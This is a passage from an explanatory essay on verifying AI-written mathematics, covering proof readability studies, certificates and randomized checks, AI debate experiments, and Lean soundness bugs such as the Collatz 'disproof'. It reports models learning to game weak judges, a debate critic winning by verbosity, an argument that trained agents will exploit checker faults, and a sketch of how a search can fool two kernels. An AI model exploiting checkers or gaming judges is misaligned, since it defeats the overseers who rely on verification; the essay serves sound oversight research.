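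*A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) prints advice that the developers of another AI system used in early runs and later dropped. The advice was to remove any named intermediate fact that the proof uses only once. In the Lean proof about √2, this would remove the line stating that 2 divides b and move its justification into the last line. Lean could still check the proof, but a reader would no longer see the fact that produces the contradiction. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) takes the opposite approach and splits long generated proofs into separate lemmas.

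Reordering a proof's steps can help a reader without changing the proof's length. In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) studied Metamath, a proof assistant that stores steps in the order most convenient for its checker. The first step in its proof that there are infinitely many primes introduces an expression that the proof doesn't use until 47 steps later. To measure the burden on a reader, they imagined a lecturer who writes each result on a blackboard and erases it once no later step needs it. If C follows from B, and D follows from A and C, then in the order A, B, C, D the board holds 1, 2, 2 and 1 results after successive steps, a total of 6. In the order B, C, A, D, it holds 1, 1, 2 and 1, a total of 5. The total is a sensible stand-in for mental effort, but it doesn't measure how well people check the reordered proofs.

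Putting formal statements and proofs in separate files can greatly reduce how much a reader has to read. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 used this layout, and El Louadi calculates that anyone who wanted to judge only the statements had to read 0.263 percent of the Lean code. For one result that was 223 lines, though judging them still took a specialist.

### Experiments with readers

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested layout by giving 125 undergraduates AI-written solutions to school arithmetic problems, each with four to seven steps. Each student saw one of four formats and judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error.

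| Format | Judged correctly | Located the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The second column of results is better evidence than the first, because students had to find the mistake. In the first, a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent. Students did significantly better with all three interactive formats than with plain text on both measures, but the differences in time between individual formats were not significant. The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and color-coded quantities, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the graph.

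*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) uses formal code to make a written proof easier to explore. An AI system translates the proof into Lean, following the order of the prose and naming each intermediate fact. This is roughly the opposite of the advice for shortening proofs. Readers see the original prose and can test it on numbers they choose. For example, one theorem is that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1). If a reader chooses x = 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the display marks the steps that no longer hold.

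In a study with 16 people, those who used this system gave more correct and more detailed answers about a proof than those who had the proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred their descriptions of the proof. The study was small and measured comprehension, not whether people could find errors. An earlier system, e-Proofs, gives reason for caution. It used video annotations to link each statement to its premises, and students liked it, but researchers measured no improvement in their comprehension.

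## Checking a result without following its derivation

People can verify some answers without following the derivation, either because the answer comes with something easier to check or because a few random tests would almost certainly expose a mistake. Most of these methods work only on precisely stated problems, but researchers are trying to extend the ideas behind them to AI output that nobody has formalized.

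### Certificates

Anyone can confirm that 8,051 isn't prime by multiplying 83 by 97. The check is the same whether someone found those factors by a clever method, a long search or luck. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra data that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check.

Satisfiability problems have certificates too. Solving one means finding out whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable meets every condition on a list. If the conditions are "p or q", "not p or q" and "not q or r", making q and r true meets all three. A program can check such a choice one condition at a time, even if there are millions of conditions.

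Certifying that no choice of values satisfies a set of conditions is harder than certifying that one does. A solver can do it by writing a formal proof that the conditions contradict each other. For example, "p or q" and "p or not q" together imply p, while "not p or q" and "not p or not q" together imply not p, so no choice of values satisfies all four. Modern solvers record steps like these, and a separate program checks them.

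The two kinds of certificate can differ greatly in size. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The certificate for the first claim is a list assigning each number to a group. The proof of the second claim took up about 200 terabytes.

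A certificate can also be short but hard to find. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has a short proof of its primality, but until 2002 nobody had a method that would always find a proof quickly (Fallis 2002, *What Do Mathematicians Want?*). A Lean file is a certificate in the same sense, and Lean's kernel checks it.

### Freivalds's test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to check a matrix product. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB, we multiply the entries of a row of A by the corresponding entries of a column of B and add the results. If both matrices are 1,000 × 1,000, each of the product's million entries takes 1,000 multiplications, so the whole product takes a billion.

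Suppose a program claims that the product is C. One round of the test goes as follows:

1. Flip a coin 1,000 times to choose a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ.

If C is correct, the lists always agree. Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, at a cost of a million multiplications each time. The total of three million is 0.3 percent of the cost of the full product. (Faster ways to multiply matrices narrow this gap but don't close it.)

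To see how the test catches a mistake, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose C has 51 instead of 50.

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | rejected |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | rejected |

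Half of the possible lists expose the error, and at least half do for any wrong matrix. If an entry in column j is wrong and every coin flip except the one for position j stays fixed, changing that flip from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two final lists by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero for both values.

A wrong matrix therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6 percent of the number needed for the full calculation. The bound holds only if the checker flips the coins after receiving C, because someone who knew the lists in advance could prepare a wrong matrix that passes.

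### Reading a random sample of a proof

Random checking works much less well on an ordinary proof, because a single false step is enough to invalidate the proof and a small sample will probably miss it. If one of a proof's 10,000 steps is false, a person who reads 100 randomly chosen steps has a 1 percent chance of finding it, and would have to read 9,500 for a 95 percent chance. Sampling is better at detecting widespread errors. If 100 of the steps were false, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63 percent of the time.

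Freivalds's test can catch a single wrong entry in a matrix product because that entry makes half of all possible tests fail. Similarly, a probabilistically checkable proof re-encodes a formal proof so that an error anywhere in it shows up almost everywhere in the new text.

Suppose a computation has 10,000 steps, each of the form a × b = c, and uses only remainders after division by some prime slightly above 10 million. The prover, whoever or whatever supplies the proof, encodes it like this:

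1. Find a polynomial A(x) whose values at x = 1, 2, …, 10,000 are the a's from the successive steps. Find B(x) and C(x) in the same way for the b's and c's. Each has degree at most 9,999.
2. Let Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 10,000), which is zero at exactly those 10,000 points. If every step is correct, A(x)B(x) − C(x) is also zero there, so it equals H(x)Z(x) for some polynomial H(x).
3. Write down the values of A, B, C and H at all of the more than 10 million points.

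The checker picks a random point x, reads four numbers, and tests whether A(x)B(x) − C(x) = H(x)Z(x). If step 5,000 is false, the left side is nonzero at x = 5,000 but the right side is zero, whatever H the prover chose. The two sides are therefore different polynomials of degree at most 19,998, so they agree at no more than 19,998 points. The checker misses the error less than 0.2 percent of the time.

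A complete construction must also test that the written values come from polynomials of low degree and that each step uses earlier results correctly. In 1992 computer scientists proved a very general version, the PCP theorem. It says that any formal proof has an encoding of manageable length for which the checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. If the statement is false, the checker rejects whatever text it is given at least half the time, and it can repeat the test to reduce the chance of accepting a false statement.

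The method needs an exact rule for every step, so nobody can apply it directly to a prose argument. A person who reads the few selected bits also learns nothing about why the theorem holds.

### An interactive proof

In an interactive proof, the checker asks questions that an honest prover can always answer but a dishonest one can only guess at. Suppose a powerful machine that we have no reason to trust claims that two networks have different structures, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. One is a ring of six points and the other is a pair of separate triangles. (These two are easy to tell apart, but networks with thousands of points may not be.) A round goes like this:

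1. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The checker relabels its points at random and sends the result to the machine.
3. The machine says which network it came from.
4. The checker compares this answer with the coin.

If the two networks have different structures, the machine can answer correctly every time. If they have the same structure, the relabeled copy contains no information about the coin flip, so the machine is right only half the time. It would then answer all of 20 rounds correctly in about one in a million attempts.

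Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input size, even if the computation takes impractically long.

The checker in the network example gets excellent evidence, but a record of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, because a checker and a machine that had agreed on the coin flips beforehand could produce the same record.

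### Proof, or only strong evidence?

Philosophers have mostly discussed random checks using the example of the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. To test a number n, it picks a random smaller number b and does a quick calculation that either proves n is composite (not prime) or is inconclusive. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the possible choices of b will prove it, so the chance that k rounds all fail to do so is at most 1/4ᵏ, or about one in a trillion for 20 rounds.

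In a primality test, a number b that exposes n is a certificate that n is composite. If none of the numbers tried exposes n, the test has produced only evidence that n is prime, and how confident we are afterward also depends on what we believed before. If n was initially 1,000 times as likely to be composite as prime, the odds that it is composite after 20 rounds that fail to expose it are about one in a billion.

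Mathematicians don't accept a random primality test as a proof, and Fallis argues that they have no good epistemic reason to refuse. They do accept a proof by trial division, which divides n by every number up to √n. For a large n, that takes so many calculations that a mistake in them is more likely than the random test giving a wrong result by chance. Being able to go back and look for mistakes doesn't justify preferring proofs, because mathematicians may not find a mistake for years, as with Kempe's proof, and someone who doubts a random test can run more rounds. A wish for understanding doesn't explain the refusal either, because trial division gives hardly any insight into why a number is prime.

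Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, proposed a reason that Fallis had missed. A proof is transferable if a suitable expert can become convinced by considering the steps on the page, without trusting the author. Suppose an author publishes 100 values of b that failed to show that n is composite. Even a composite n may have 100 such values, so readers have to trust that the author chose them at random.

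If everyone took the values from a fixed source, such as the digits of π, an author with some freedom to choose n could search for a composite number that happens to pass the primality test. Easwaran mainly describes the standard that mathematicians follow, and leaves open whether they should follow it.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can choose their own random numbers. Readers of ordinary proofs also supply steps in their own way. To check that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals. Jackson considers the author's list of random numbers a historical detail, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma differently. On this view, the mathematical content is the claim that n is prime and a method readers can use to convince themselves of it. Fallis later argued in *Probabilistic proofs and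 the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians completely reject random tests.

Jackson (2018) later added an argument from consistency in *What is a Theorem?*. Mathematicians accept the four-color theorem even though its proof relies on a computer, which could malfunction. Jackson argues that if they ignore that tiny risk, they can't consistently reject a random test merely because it has an equally tiny risk of giving a wrong result by chance.

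Hamami objects in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* that if passing a probabilistic primality test let us know that n is prime, we could deduce that no untested number b would show n to be composite. That would be like knowing that a lottery ticket will lose because the odds against it are so high, and most epistemologists deny that we can know this. Hamami concludes that we know only that n is very probably prime, but allows that we may still be justified in believing that it is prime.

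Easwaran is right about the author's record, and Jackson is right about readers who repeat the test. People who rely on a random check should therefore make the random choices themselves or have someone they trust make them. Hamami's objection is about what counts as knowledge, and it gives little reason not to rely on a result with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

### Debate between AI models

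These methods don't apply directly to a legal summary or a research plan, because neither has an exact rule for what counts as an error. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who may be able to settle a narrow dispute even if they can't evaluate the whole answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one model writes a large code change and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function's steps, and the second challenges a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version than the one in use. The judge only has to look up the version number.

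The original debate proposal includes a proof that a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. It presents its complexity arguments as "analogies only", since nobody expects real models to play perfectly. Shamir's theorem already covered PSPACE with only one prover, but his method needs algebra. In a debate, an opponent replaces the algebra, so human judgment can be used to check a step.

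A judge can settle a debate about a long computation by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a computation of 2²⁰ (about a million) simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every operation, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads only 23 bits: 20 that identify the operation, two for its inputs and one for its output. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of the results she wrote down must be wrong, and Bob wins by pointing to it.

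This works only if Bob can find the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number N is prime because no integer from 2 to √N divides it. She splits this into two claims, one for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. Bob has run the Miller–Rabin test and knows that N is composite, so at least one of her claims must be false. But he can't tell which without factoring N, which may be far too hard for both debaters. If the rules make him choose, he may challenge a true claim and lose. In this case Bob could show the judge his test, but many bad arguments have no such shortcut. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen both in theory and in early debate experiments.

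In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability, perhaps 50 percent. Alice, rather than Bob, must then pick one and argue that his figure is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably win. The researchers proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does.

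An honest Alice can also win, but only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If she has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true.

This condition seems to exclude many long proofs. If a proof needs all of its 10,000 steps and each is independently 99.99 percent likely to be right, the whole proof has only a 37 percent chance of being right. A program with many overlapping tests suits the protocol better, because the evidence that it works doesn't depend on any single test. An error survived in the paper's own written proof, where a faulty definition of stability made the main theorem wrong in an earlier version, and three of the coauthors found and fixed the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work and also looks for protocols that consult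 human judgment as few times as possible.

### Debates with real judges

Experiments with debate before 2025 gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Some of that benefit probably came from showing the judge evidence rather than from improving the judge's ability to check an argument.

In newer experiments the judge, usually a weaker AI model, can see the whole problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. One critique gave almost all the benefit,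 and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. When a weaker model judged the solutions without a critic, the model in training learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

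The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning improved. The critic also had to stay within 150 words. Without a limit, it learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence about human judges. Its 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

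| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then a majority vote decided | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results afterward from the same judgments, so voting wasn't tested in a separate experiment. Discussion made almost no difference once people had read the debate.

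The improvement is real but easy to overstate. People who read a debate alone started below 50 percent accuracy, so they would have improved to about 50 percent even by abandoning their first answers and guessing. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Confident judgments were more reliable. When people were at least 85 percent confident, they were right 75 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

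*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate demands too much of judges. It proposes instead that the models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Prover–verifier training is meant to make answers easier to check. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. The prover sometimes has to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, which teaches the verifier to resist deception. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting all of the prover's correct solutions and rejecting all incorrect solutions from any source.

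Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to school mathematics in 2024. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. The model solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

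In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping the same answer. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0 percent of problems right, the rewritten solutions got 56.9 percent, and their version of the older method got 22.3 percent. The rewritten solution doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning, so a reader would be checking an argument for the answer rather than how the solver found it. Kim and Lee saw the solutions become shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately.

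## What a proof assistant guarantees and how it can fail

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, and the kernel and everything it depends on work correctly, then the formal statement being proved follows from certain axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. The statement may still not mean what people intended, and the axioms may not be true.

Most mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms, and few mathematicians would object to any of them:

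- `propext`: if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so either can replace the other.
- `Quot.sound`: if we sort objects into classes by some relation, related objects belong to the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: we can pick an element from any type that has one. (A type is roughly Lean's counterpart of a set.)

Mathematicians who learned set theory may be less sure about Lean's logic, a form of type theory. Hales reassures them by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner translates set theory into a type theory of this kind, and translates one version of the type theory back into set theory with added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply a contradiction in the enlarged set theory.

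A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to "prove" anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean what it says. For Lean it includes:

- the axioms and rules, which must not contradict one another;
- the kernel, which must apply those rules correctly;
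- the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a running program, and the runtime library that manages its memory and its arithmetic with large numbers;
- the operating system and the processor;
- the software that shows the statement to a reader, since unusual notation can make one formal statement look like another.

Faults occur outside the kernel. In April 2026, *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, described a memory fault that affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. The fault was in the runtime function that reads files. Hardware can also be faulty. Hales quoted Andy Grove, a former president of Intel, as concluding that "no microprocessor is ever perfect". A chance hardware error is easy to guard against by repeating the check on another machine.

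Tactics and AI systems are outside the trusted base, since the kernel checks whatever they produce. This is why designers try to keep kernels small. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, the kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines, so people can check it by hand. HOL Light's creator, John Harrison, also checked the kernel with other proof assistants.

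### Mechanical tests for an AI-written project

Writing on Xena in November 2026, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean": whether the code states what people say it proves, whether it compiles, whether it relies on undeclared axioms, and whether another kernel also accepts it. A computer can answer the last three, and Lean users have added a few more mechanical tests. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's pages.

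To compile a project, Lean runs the tactics in every file and passes the results to the kernel. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine. In principle anyone can repeat such a check, but few people have the hardware, and Buzzard had to use a machine supplied by the company whose work he was checking.

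An unfinished project can also compile, because the word `sorry` tells Lean to accept a statement without a proof:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry

#print axioms two_plus_two
-- 'two_plus_two' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean compiles this with only a warning. The last command reveals the gap because Lean stores `sorry` as part of the proof, as *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains. The command's output includes `sorryAx` even if the placeholder is in a different file that the theorem relies on.

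The same command reveals any axiom that an author has added. It also shows when a proof relies on `native_decide`, which settles a question by running compiled code instead of having the kernel work out the answer. The compiler and the functions it uses then have to be correct too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Lean 4.33.1 marked a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of the theorem as correct because of a fault in a function that extracts part of a text string. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms shows that the proof depends on compiled code.

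A theorem's axiom list can change even when nobody edits its proof. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem whose list gained `Classical.choice` between Lean 4.35.0 and 4.36.0, because Lean started using a different proof of a supporting fact. Anyone who publishes an axiom list should therefore name the version of Lean that produced it.

Another test replays the finished proofs by exporting them and checking them again in a fresh process. This helps because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, such as tactics, and a hostile program could interfere with the kernel. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel fault that only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) point out that such code already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

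Replaying a proof doesn't confirm that it proves the theorem people asked for. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) recommended SafeVerify, which compares the finished theorem with a reference file that contains the statement but no proof. At the time, SafeVerify trusted any imported file, so a project with many files also needed a separate replay. The Lean project now recommends a similar tool, Comparator, for proofs that may be deceptive. According to its instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user names a "challenge" file, a "solution" file, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. The user can also have Comparator run nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

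In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried such tests on seven tiny files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime number.

| What is wrong with the file | Number of files | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it proves 2 + 2 = 4) | 1 | |
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |
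| An added axiom or a placeholder | 2 | The list of axioms |
| A step that skipped the kernel | 1 | Replaying the proof |

Sonny designed these files to fool people, so the numbers don't measure how common each problem is. Artificial Wasteland found something similar in files that nobody designed to deceive. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

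### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception.

On July 25, 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, which showed that the problem was in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the Lean team proposed a fix within an hour. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, reviewed and improved the fix, and a corrected version came out the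 same day.

The fault involved nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by how to build it, and it is nested if the definition uses the new type inside another type. For example, a family tree could consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean's kernel didn't check some of the information in such definitions. Nanoda did check it but had an unrelated gap, and the Collatz file exploited both. Nanoda's gap had been public for about a week, and Bailey's current version no longer had it. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

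De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Someone writing proofs in the ordinary way wouldn't have run into it, because the part of Lean that prepares definitions for the kernel makes the check that the kernel was missing. Some people suggested restricting the programs that can bypass that part. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also alter Lean's stored files or its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

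The conclusion was also unusually likely to attract attention. A file that used the same fault to "prove" something mathematicians already believed might have gone unexamined for much longer.

### Other faults that AI systems helped find

The Collatz fault was one of a series, which Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) says insiders called "the summer of Lean soundness bugs".

| Fault in Lean | Found with | What limited the harm |
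|---|---|---|
| Runtime function for reading files (April) | AI-assisted testing | The kernel's rules were unaffected |
| Kernel (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was unaffected |
| Kernel, nested types (July) | AI-assisted Collatz file | Current nanoda had no such gap |
| Several more kernel mistakes (July) | An OpenAI cybersecurity model | Nanoda caught all of them |
| String function (September) | GPT-5.6 | The axiom list reveals the reliance on compiled code |

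Later release notes for Lean distinguish faults that require hostile code in the same process from faults that remain after export. A replay with the official kernel prevents the first kind but not the second, so Comparator users also need an external checker such as nanoda.

Breitner suggested that the Collatz fault and nanoda's gap were discovered so close together because AI models had become strong enough to find them. That would also explain the rest of the series, and it would mean that the faults already existed but nobody had looked hard enough. The discoveries don't suggest that ordinary results in Lean's library, Mathlib, are false. By October, a new kernel whose rules Claude had proved consistent could check all of Mathlib.

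Proof assistants other than Lean have had such faults too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) attributes several soundness bugs in Rocq to the kernel's treatment of pattern matching in recursive functions. Isabelle, which Paulson created, has also had soundness bugs.

### Paulson on what belongs in a kernel

Paulson thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants construct inductive types and recursive functions from the few basic principles of set theory or simple type theory, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, and the Collatz fault was in the code that handles them. Paulson admits that constructing inductive types from basic principles is hard work.

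Paulson also doubts the value of storing proofs so that a second program can check them. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first car breaks down. Robin Milner showed in the 1970s that a programming language can prevent any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, and a system built this way doesn't need to keep the full proof. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

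The point about kernel size is persuasive, and Lean's developers are working on simpler kernels themselves. The spare-car comparison was less fair, because nanoda's current version had already fixed the fault that the Collatz file relied on. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further faults that OpenAI's model had found. Researchers had gone looking for these faults, so they aren't quite the kind of case Paulson asked for, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses. Stored proofs also let people run the check in a separate process, away from any code that came with the proof.

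Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness, or Candle, which he calls "the ultimate". Candle is a version of HOL Light that its developers have proved correct.

### Why two checkers don't square the risk

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a bad proof with probability p. The chance that both accept it is p times the chance that the second accepts it given that the first has. If their errors are independent, that second chance is also p, so the chance that both accept it is p². With p = 1/1,000, that is one in a million.

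However, the same version of a kernel always returns the same result for the same file, so the randomness in p can only come from how the bad proofs are produced. The calculation is reasonable for honest mistakes, because the reasons a mathematician gets a sign wrong have nothing to do with gaps in either kernel.

The calculation fails when a system searches for a file that passes both checkers. If it tries a million bad proofs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

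1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Three million attempts raise the chance of fooling both checkers to 95 percent. A search that looks for a weakness in each checker separately needs far fewer, an average of 1,000 attempts per checker. If a single file can exploit both weaknesses, about 2,000 attempts achieve what would otherwise take a million. The Collatz file exploited two unrelated faults, so separate causes do not hinder such a search.

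Training can lead an AI system to search for faults in a proof checker even if nobody intends it. If training rewards the system whenever the checker accepts its proof, it also rewards false proofs that exploit the checker's faults. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that AI agents trained this way will learn to exploit weak formal tools, as they have exploited other tests.

Checkers with the same design can also have the same fault. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, another kernel for Lean, had the same gap as the official one because its treatment of inductive types follows the official code. A second kernel helps most when someone wrote it independently. Users also need its latest version, since publicly known faults are the easiest to find.

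### Proving a kernel correct

A proof that a kernel is consistent gives stronger protection than a check by a second kernel, because it covers every file the kernel could accept, including files that a search would find. In October 2026, De Moura announced con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean to have such a proof. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless that set theory contains one. The extra assurance doesn't make checking slower. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31 percent fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

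The proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two kernels deliberately share their logic, but they use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to have the same fault. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included both, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all on a project.

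AI systems have now scanned Lean's kernel for faults. According to Huxiu, Hales asks how anyone can show that these systems didn't leave a hidden flaw or a back door while finding and repairing the faults. He doesn't deny that machine-written proofs have great potential, but he worries that mathematicians may lose a sound basis for judging the whole chain of verification once AI systems write the proofs and also help to maintain the checker.

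His question applies to con-leche, since Claude wrote it. But Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a false proof would have had to exploit a fault in that kernel as well. People can also read changes to the official kernel, as Breitner did with the Collatz fix, and these changes are far shorter than the proofs the kernel checks. A hidden flaw seems unlikely as long as people who understand kernels keep reviewing the changes and the theorem about con-leche.

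The size of new projects is a more immediate problem. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current method of running external kernels can't handle libraries that large. His team is working on a more compact export format and ways for external kernels to check a project in stages.

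## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A formal statement is faithful if it means what the people who rely on it take it to mean. A kernel can't check this, because the intended meaning isn't in the file. Kevin Buzzard shows on Xena how easily two lines of Lean can go wrong. With the letters changed, his example looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
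```

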